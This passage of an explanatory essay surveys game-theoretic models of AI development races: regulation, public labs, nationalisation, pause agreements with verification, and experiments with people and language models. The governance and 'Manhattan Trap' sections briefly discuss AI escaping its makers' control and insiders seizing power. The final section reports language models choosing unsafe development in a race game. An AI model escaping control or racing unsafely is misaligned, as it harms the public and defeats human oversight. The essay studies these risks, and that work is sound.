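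A government that rations computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

In the model, firms also have an honest reason to ask for regulation. If a rule limited each of the five firms in the simplified version to putting 10% of its computing power into speed, the risk would fall to 10%, and each firm's expected loss of 0.07 would become a gain of about 0.03. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita applies this to real AI companies, which may be acting out of self-interest as well as public spirit when they ask for rules that bind everyone.

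If one firm convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down as well, though in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that firm gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize.

The result on the number of firms is less secure. Polborn (2025) earlier studied a race in which all players end up equally reckless and only the most reckless one determines how far they can go. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. A government that merges five labs into two could therefore reduce the danger in the other model but increase it in Polborn's. Merging them into one would end the domestic race in both.

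### A public lab among private ones

A public lab adds a competitor, which usually reduces safety in the 2026 model. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare. It offers a safer route to AGI and may encourage private firms to be more careful. According to UChicago Harris, Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea.

In the simplified version with five firms, adding a sixth that behaved like the rest would raise the risk from 26.7% to 27.4%. If the sixth developer were instead a public lab that had the same computing power as each firm but put only 10% of it into speed, the risk would fall to 25.6%. The improvement is small because the lab would win only 7% of the time. With four times as much computing power as each private firm, it would win 23% of the time and reduce the risk to 23.0%.

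The private firms hardly change their behaviour in these cases, since they gain nothing if the public lab wins. If a safe public win were worth half as much to each firm as a win of its own, the firms would put less into speed and the overall risk would fall to 21.2%. A public lab could give firms this stake in its success by licensing its AI to everyone on good terms.

A slow public lab does not help when a small lead is decisive. In the two-lab example, the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader can hold a safety level of 0.4. If a public lab as capable as the leader kept its safety level at 0.6, it would lose, and the chance of disaster would remain 60%. If it chose 0.3, the leading private lab would have to drop just below that to beat it, so the public lab would have made the race more dangerous.

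A government therefore has to pay for a lab near the frontier and then keep it from racing. Building such a lab takes far more talent and computing power than the federal centre for AI standards can afford. Keeping it from racing may be harder, because officials who have spent that much will want to show results.

### When the winner expects to lose part of the prize

A government can change the race without building anything, if the labs expect it to take part of the prize from whoever wins. Suppose that both labs in the two-lab example expect a winner to lose 0.3 of the prize to the state. This could mean a certain loss of 30% or a 30% chance of losing everything. A safe win is now worth 0.7, while a lab that loses to a safe rival still gets 0.5. The follower overtakes when

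(s − 0.2) × 0.7 > 0.5 × s,

so the highest safety level that the leader can hold is 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.7.

| Expected loss to the state | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 55% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0% | 0.63 | 0.50 |

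Even the leader does better when it expects to lose part of its prize, because it is more likely to survive and collect the rest. The risk falls fastest when winning is worth only slightly more than losing. The first 0.1 lowers it by only 5 percentage points, and the last 0.075 lowers it by the remaining 30.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the same idea with a different model. It identifies a "suicide region", conditions under which competition makes firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose from doing so. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to be first, and making firms liable for harm raises the cost of unsafe deployment.

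The effect depends on what the state takes and from whom. If it pays the winner full market value, the winner loses nothing and the safety level stays at 0.4. Many calls for nationalization involve compensation, but Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare".

The state must also take more from the winner than from the loser. Suppose the follower's 0.5 is the profit it would make as runner-up, and the government owns 30% of both labs. The follower's payoffs from winning and losing both shrink by 30%, so its choice doesn't change and the leader's safety level returns to 0.4. This is a problem for plans to take equal stakes in every leading lab. Even if the loser's payoff were untouched, a 5% stake would raise the safety level only to about 0.42, though a 50% stake would then be enough for full safety.

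The effect is also weaker if the follower fears state control of AI, no matter who builds it. Such a follower would value a rival's win less if the state were going to take the rival's AI afterwards. If that fear lowered the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.35, the leader could again hold only 0.4.

The state might instead take over both labs before either wins, at a time unrelated to their choices. Each lab then plans for the case in which no takeover happens, and the safety level in that case remains 0.4. Safety can improve only if the takeover happens, because a single project with no rival could choose full safety if the government wanted it to.

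### How labs might respond to the threat

The calculation so far holds the lead fixed, but investors would probably put less money into labs that the state might seize. Some of that money pays for safety research, so less investment could make AI either safer or more dangerous, as more expensive computing power can in the model of Jensen and colleagues.

Investors might also pull out of the leading lab first, since it is the most likely to win and be seized. If this halved the lead to 0.1, the safety level would be 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.2 = 0.35, which is lower than with no threat. The threat stops improving safety once the lead falls below about 0.11.

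Dolan notes that state ownership might deter private investors, but that they might also see it as a sign that a company is too big to fail. Intel's value quintupled in about ten months after the government bought its stake. But Intel's investors gained a powerful backer and had no reason to expect confiscation.

A lab might also try to make itself too important to seize. The leading labs are already embedded in cloud services, energy contracts and business software, and the Cairo Review cites this as one reason Washington is likely to avoid a direct takeover. If the follower believed that winning would protect it from seizure, it would ignore the threat, and the leader's safety level would return to 0.4. The same would happen if the follower could move abroad with its staff and models. This would be true even if the government could still seize the leader, because the follower decides whether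 to overtake.

Becoming indispensable could backfire on a lab, though, because a government that relies on a model for its defence has more reason to want the final say over it. The Cairo Review lists military dependence as one of four events likely to increase state control.

The triggers for a takeover can also distort a lab's behaviour. If the government is likely to step in when a lab admits that a model is too dangerous to release, labs have a reason not to admit it. The government can counter this by reacting even more strongly to concealment, but only if it has inspectors who can detect it. A lab that expects a takeover within two years may also hurry to win the race before then, hoping to be strong enough to resist.

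Seizure after a win might fail, because the state has to take the prize from a company that has just built the most capable AI in the world. If the labs thought a winner had an even chance of resisting successfully, the expected loss would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the safety level from 0.7 to about 0.49.

### A state that wants to win

Once a government controls a lab, the government's goals replace those of the shareholders. It may care more about winning than they did, which would lead the lab to take more risks. It may also care more about avoiding a disaster, since it answers to people who would suffer from one without having owned shares, and that would make the lab more cautious.

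In the two-lab example, a disaster has so far been worth 0 to each lab. If it instead costs the follower an amount D, the leader's highest safety level becomes lead × (1 + D) / enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that a government takes over the follower:

| Who controls the follower | Enmity | Cost of a disaster | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
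| A government that is keener to win | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| A government that counts harm to the public | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| A government that does both | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

If the government takes over the leader instead, the government's eagerness matters less, because the follower's temptation limits the safety level. But a foreign follower might find a government's win harder to accept than a company's, which would raise the follower's enmity and lower the safety level.

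The current US administration seems more eager to win the race than the labs whose leaders have called for a slower pace. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

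Other parts of the state, and most voters, see it differently. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override the president's veto. A project under the executive's control would therefore probably have had the second row's goals in 2026. Those goals could change after an election, but a lab's owners cannot count on them changing or staying the same.

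### One project and the people who run it

A single national project might end the race at home, but it would put the most powerful AI under one chain of command. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with a "light-touch" world in which private labs continue much as they do now. They think a project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, because one organisation can apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading. But they think the risk of losing control of AI would remain high, and the risks of war and of harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, would rise from medium to high.

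These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who want an international halt and consider both alternatives unacceptably dangerous. But the trade-off between the alternatives is real, because an official or executive who wants to abuse AI faces rivals with similar systems when there are several labs, whereas in a single project the main obstacles are the project's own rules.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such rules without taking a position on whether the project should exist. A board of technical experts would have binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what models are allowed to do. The project would have to stop at risk thresholds set in advance, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At each formal checkpoint, developers would have to make a positive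 case that continuing was safe.

Technical teams would have to report to the people who can act on their information, both at regular intervals and whenever they scaled up computing power by a set amount or a model showed a listed capability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

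She also proposes an internal audit, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and a channel for staff to raise objections anonymously and get them resolved. Another body would prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power, and for the discovery that the project cannot build AGI safely. In that case, leaders should be willing to abandon the race and negotiate.

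These checks answer part of the objection. At a lab under commercial pressure, the only people with the authority to stop a training run may be the executives who want it, whereas this project would have a board that could stop one. But Congress would have to give the board that authority. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to centralise AI development without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to compel contracts and control the supply of computing power, although lawyers dispute how far that law reaches. A project created this way would start without its most important check, and the president would have little reason to ask Congress for it later.

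*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes spreading control more widely through a joint project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. Access to advanced chips would be a main reason to join. Belfield argues that this could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. No single government could redirect it as easily, though one that supplied most of the chips would still have a great deal of influence.

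The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be longer than the race lasts. He also assumes that frontier training will become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability at least threefold each year. If that continues, labs outside the project could reach its earlier capabilities on much smaller clusters. The partners would then have to keep finding and stopping those labs, or keep racing to stay ahead of them.

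## Governments that race one another

A joint project like Belfield's would require governments to trust one another enough to share their best AI. Most models of races between states instead assume two countries that each fear what the other would do with a lead. These models resemble those of labs, except that countries, rather than labs, decide how much safety to give up for speed.

In the two-lab example, state involvement mainly changes enmity. A company that comes second can still make money, but a government may fear that a foreign rival with the most powerful AI could dominate it, and may consider that outcome as bad as a disaster. Suppose state involvement raises enmity from 0.5 to 1 while the lead stays at 0.2.

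| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |

Higher enmity also undermines the agreement that could work between labs, in which the leader wins at full safety and the follower settles for half the value of a win. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's win, so it would secretly break the agreement unless it was certain to be caught. Rival states need a bargain that gives the follower something, such as access to the technology or a pause that binds both sides.

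State involvement does not always raise enmity this much. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between states and attribute enmity to existing hostility and to how far the technology would shift the balance of power. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks to be first with a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

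### What rivals know about each other

In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where a higher score only improves the odds, a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is small, research is so unpredictable that a better score hardly helps. As m grows, the better score becomes certain to win. Solving their equations for the example, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that both states know, gives these results:

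| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 4% |
| 5 | 62% | 58% |
| 10 | 73% | 76% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Two hostile states with similar capabilities can therefore be very careful if neither expects to gain much by hurrying.

The Armstrong model's finding that public knowledge of capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge also depends on decisiveness. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. At that level, a state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65% chance of winning.

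The order changes because, as m falls and a small advantage stops being decisive, close rivals quickly become more careful, while weak states change their behaviour much less. Close rivals are the main danger when capabilities are public, and weak states are the main danger when each state knows only its own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public knowledge might have prevented much of the rush. In the space race, by contrast, the Americans learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik that they were close behind, and they launched their own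 satellite within four months. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they don't test the model, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

A race may also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they had become secretive and were working much faster. If AI follows the same pattern, openness between governments would help most early on and could become dangerous near the end. But governments can't take back what a rival has already learned. The model leaves out their choice of what to reveal.

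### When falling behind makes a state reckless

In the two-lab example, a bigger lead either increases safety or leaves it unchanged. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different result in a draft model where states can wait. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up by chance over time. In every period, it can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. A state at the third level can deploy safely. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

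A simplified version shows why a state that has fallen behind might gamble. Say that it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 9% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses anyway. Deploying gives it −0.11 − 0.8 × e, and waiting gives it −e. It therefore deploys when

0.2 × e > 0.11,

which means when enmity is above 0.55.

If the same state caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful at much lower risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader if enmity is high and the weaker state has a reasonable chance of winning without catching up. If enmity is moderate or the weaker state has little chance, it stays out until it catches up, and the close race is more dangerous. For a government that wants to hold back a bitter rival, the worst outcome may be a partial success that leaves the rival willing to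 take large risks and still able to win.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back from deploying their most powerful version if its risk is just above 20%. If research brings the risk to just below 17%, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Further safety improvements then reduce that chance. At higher enmity, states are already willing to deploy riskier versions, so safety research is more likely to help.

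### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

Both of these models let states choose how careful to be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reduces the decision to whether to accelerate. Exactly one of two countries will build AGI, and that country gets A while the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, its rival's chance of building AGI falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

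With A at 10, B at 4 and x at 0.3, a country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal pace** | 7 | 5.8 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 8.2 − c | 7 − c |

If c is below 1.2, accelerating pays whatever the rival does, although both would be better off at the normal pace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 1.2, each country prefers the normal pace as long as its rival keeps to it. The game then has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

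(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Whatever the value of c, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because a second racer is assumed to add no danger. If a second racer added more than 1.2, a country would prefer to hold back even when its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list added danger from a second racer as a possible extension.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. If c is 1, a country expects to gain 0.2 by accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives. In the other rounds, its payoff comes from ordinary AI and depends on its pace. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round and countries must stick to one pace, holding back is stable when it earns at least 0.02 more than accelerating alone in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 0.2 more. Holding back therefore becomes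 harder to sustain as AGI seems nearer.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage. In its one-shot game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

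Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any state that tries to dominate through AI to face preventive sabotage by its rivals. They think this threat could keep the peace, and compare it to nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat is not credible. If that is right, it would not deter a state from seeking dominance, though a rival might still attempt sabotage.

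Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing defeats its own purpose. They accept two assumptions that people often use to justify a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and want above all to survive. On those assumptions, they see three dangers:

- A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a reason to attack the winner's data centres before the project is finished.
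- An AI powerful enough to defeat a major army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of the AI would gain the same advantage over their own country, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think a state would rather have no race than win one. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. They call this a trust dilemma. With p as the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

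10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above about 11%. Verification could be poor and still be good enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would cooperate. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that trusted its own engineers and thought an attack unlikely might well value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build one.

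Some researchers doubt that slowing down would be safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

If the states do want to avoid a race, the follower needs a reason to let the leader stay ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes that the leader share some of its technology. In the paper's model, both states can fund research, which produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. One of these discoveries will be transformative AI, after which the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

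Under the proposed deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The follower gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. The leader no longer faces competition from the follower and has fewer accidents.

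The deal has to suit both sides, which may happen only when the gap between them is a certain size. In one example, the winner would gain 1 per period and the loser would lose 4. The deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the follower would rather try to win. At three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it would stop sharing. If the loser would lose 1 instead of 4, the leader won't share at any gap, because losing is no longer bad enough to make sharing worthwhile.

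The leader could offer money instead, but its lead would then keep growing. At some point the follower would be too far behind to compete, and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would go back to racing before then, so the leader might never get a deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough to be a threat. In some cases, though, only money works, because both sides may accept payments when they could not agree to share technology.

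Stafford and Trager find that some deals hold even if the leader can't tell whether the follower is doing secret research. This can happen when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful, because secret research is then not worthwhile. The finding is less reassuring if both governments expect the race to end soon.

One historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that would have denied them the weapons and offered little in return. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty only after its drafters added promises of civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The promised technology may not be the main reason the others don't, because alliances also protected many of them, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian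 nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons.

For AI, the two sides would have to agree on which technology is safe to share. Knowledge that improves a commercial model may also bring a country closer to building a dangerous one. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous data centres, but they acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make one harder to detect. American chip controls also work against this kind of bargain, because the United States may see no reason to offer one if the controls widen its lead enough.

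### Why an agreement may run out

A pause that binds both countries avoids the question of what to share, but each must be able to react if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long they would have to react. It uses the same takeoff scenario as Gan's model of labs and adds a foreign follower six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, and so needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

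Each country's payoff in the agreement game is:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 32%, when its expected payoff falls to about 2.5 (3.2 − 2.2 × 0.32). Inspectors therefore need at least a 32% chance of detecting cheating before the follower catches up. The less time they have, the more monitoring the countries need.

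Both countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, inspectors would discover a secret programme. At a cost of 27 per unit, each country will pay for at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 units.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Can the agreement continue? |
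|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The time to catch up shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed. In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

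Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from ever starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, a pause becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. Agreement is harder between rivals with similar computing power. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

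Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's scenario, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the end of the takeoff period first. If the model counted only who finished first, the follower would have much less to gain by cheating.

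In this model, fear of disaster makes a pause more attractive, as Katzke and Futerman would expect, but it also makes the threat to restart less believable. With the risks in Gan's takeoff scenario, a race that began at the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a race, and the rival knows this. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race less deadly and the threat believable again. In this scenario, the agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10.

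### When labs do not simply obey

Unlike most models of labs, models of states include governments, but they tend to treat a country's labs as obedient parts of the state. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices and can always speed up by moving resources away from safety. Stafford and Trager count private research as a state's own if that state has better access to it than its rival does.

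In 2026, neither the United States nor China behaved like a single player. American lab leaders asked for a slower pace, but the president refused. Chinese technology companies wanted American chips that their own government kept out.

A model could include both governments and labs as players in a two-level game. Each government would set rules for its own labs while watching the rival government. Each lab would then decide how careful to be, given its government's rules and its competitors at home and abroad. Labs could also lobby, hide their work or move to another country, and governments would have to allow for these responses when choosing their rules.

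In a small example of how the levels interact, two equally capable countries each have one lab. Strict rules keep a lab's safety level at 0.8, and lax rules let it fall to 0.6. The country with laxer rules wins the race, and if the rules are the same, each country has an even chance. Enmity is 1, so a rival's safe win is worth nothing to the other country. In a disaster, each government loses either only the prize or the prize and an additional 2 for the harm to its people.

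| Own rules | Rival's rules | Payoff if a disaster costs nothing extra | Payoff if a disaster costs an extra 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0.4 | 0 |
| Lax | Strict | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Strict | Lax | 0 | −0.8 |
| Lax | Lax | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Without the extra cost, each government does better with lax rules whatever its rival does. Both therefore weaken their rules to help their labs, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. Neither gains an advantage, and each government's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

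If a disaster lowers a government's payoff by an extra 2, the government keeps strict rules as long as it is at least 60% confident that its rival will too. If the extra loss is 4, it needs to be only about 33% confident. Both governments must fear a disaster for both to keep strict rules. If one doesn't mind a disaster, it will choose lax rules, and strict rules in the other country will then only help the lax country win.

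The labs can upset this balance. Suppose that political support from its labs adds 0.3 to a government's payoff when it weakens its rules. Its payoff from being the only one to weaken them then rises from −0.2 to 0.1, above the 0 it gets by staying strict. Labs can also get lax rules without offering anything, by persuading their government that the rival is about to race. Once the government's confidence that its rival will stay strict falls below 60%, it will weaken its own rules in self-defence.

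*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes companies and officials invoking international competition to argue against AI regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. That spring, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters said the ban was necessary to stay ahead of China. The article calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a security policy, because a country that gives up safety rules gains only a brief advantage. By its figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

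The argument is strong if AI develops gradually over many years, but in a takeoff lasting 18 months, a few months' lead could matter a lot. The article's claim that good rules often help innovation also relies on research into environmental regulation, which may not apply to a rule that deliberately slows frontier AI.

Gan's scenario suggests that some domestic rules become dangerous when a foreign rival is racing. If we ignore the rival, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leading country's own labs cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With the rival racing, the same ceiling raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the rival time to catch up. But a rule that fixes capability research at 5% of computing power and safety research at 25% reduces the worldwide risk to 41%. A government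 worried about a rival therefore has reason to choose its rules carefully, but not to go without them.

A government's control over its own labs also affects what it can promise abroad. If inspectors found a secret training run at an American lab during a pause, China could not easily tell whether Washington had approved it, and might restart its own programme either way. Domestic inspectors would therefore help a government keep its labs within the rules and convince a rival that it can do so.

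### Whether there is a race at all

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites several scholars who reject the idea of an AI arms race, including Paul Scharre and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be focusing on frontier models while China focuses on using AI across its economy, in which case the two countries are competing with different goals.

This would change the RAND game considerably. If a country that came second could still adopt the technology widely, B might be 9 instead of 4. A country would then gain only 0.2 by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If the danger outweighed that gain, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. If the second country could copy the first cheaply and learn from its mistakes, B might exceed A, and neither country would have a reason to hurry.

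In early 2026, China kept out most of the American chips it could have bought, which fits this view better than an all-out race to AGI. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would probably have bought the chips. But China may also have been preparing for a longer race, in which having its own chip industry would matter more.

Believing in a race can be harmful even if there are reasons to doubt that one exists. In the RAND game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too, even if the rival had planned to hold back. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project. They quote Albert Einstein as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

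## What experiments and simulations have tested

Some predictions about AI races draw on the atomic bomb project, which is a single case, and most others come from mathematical models. Researchers have begun to test some of these predictions on people and on language models, but most of their studies include either a race or governments, not both. A few tabletop games include both but have no comparison group.

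### People racing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. As in the imitation model of Han and colleagues, an unsafe choice moved a company forward one and a half steps instead of one and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company with the most steps won a prize worth £2, or half of it in a tie.

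A winner could still lose all its earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the winner's share of unsafe rounds, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no setback, however many unsafe rounds it had played.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report what an evolutionary model of this game predicts. In the model's main version, almost everyone is unsafe until the maximum risk is very high, and then almost no one is. People behaved quite differently:

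| Maximum setback risk | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Unsafe choices people made after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for gambling would affect how often they were unsafe. The data supported neither. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, was somewhat more reckless than the other two. The evolutionary model fit the results only when they assumed that players respond weakly to what earns more and quite often try something at random.

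The maximum risk may also have mattered less than it seems. In a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, a player can win the whole prize with one unsafe round. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, that player's chance of a setback would be only 10%.

A rival's last move was a better predictor of what players did. A player who was otherwise equally likely to choose either option had a 70% chance of choosing the unsafe one if the rival had done so in the previous round. This supports models in which developers respond to one another, such as the one by Fudenberg and Koh.

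The experiment supports the idea, from models of states, that a competitor that falls behind will gamble, but only modestly and less strongly than its title suggests. When both players had made safe choices in the previous round, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When the player's own last choice was unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafely again.

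Both patterns would need to be confirmed by another experiment, because the researchers looked for them after their original hypotheses had failed. The behaviour of people competing for £2, 44% of them from South Africa, is also a weak basis for inferring how a lab's board would act. Two features of the rules matter more for race models. A setback hurt only the company that caused it, whereas in the Armstrong model a disaster hurts everyone. Players also saw each other's moves after every round, while real labs can hide their progress for months.

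### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared the models' first five rounds with people's. They also used a statistical model to find which facts about the race best predicted each player's next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who is ahead, and by how much |
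| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum setback risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | The rival's last move |
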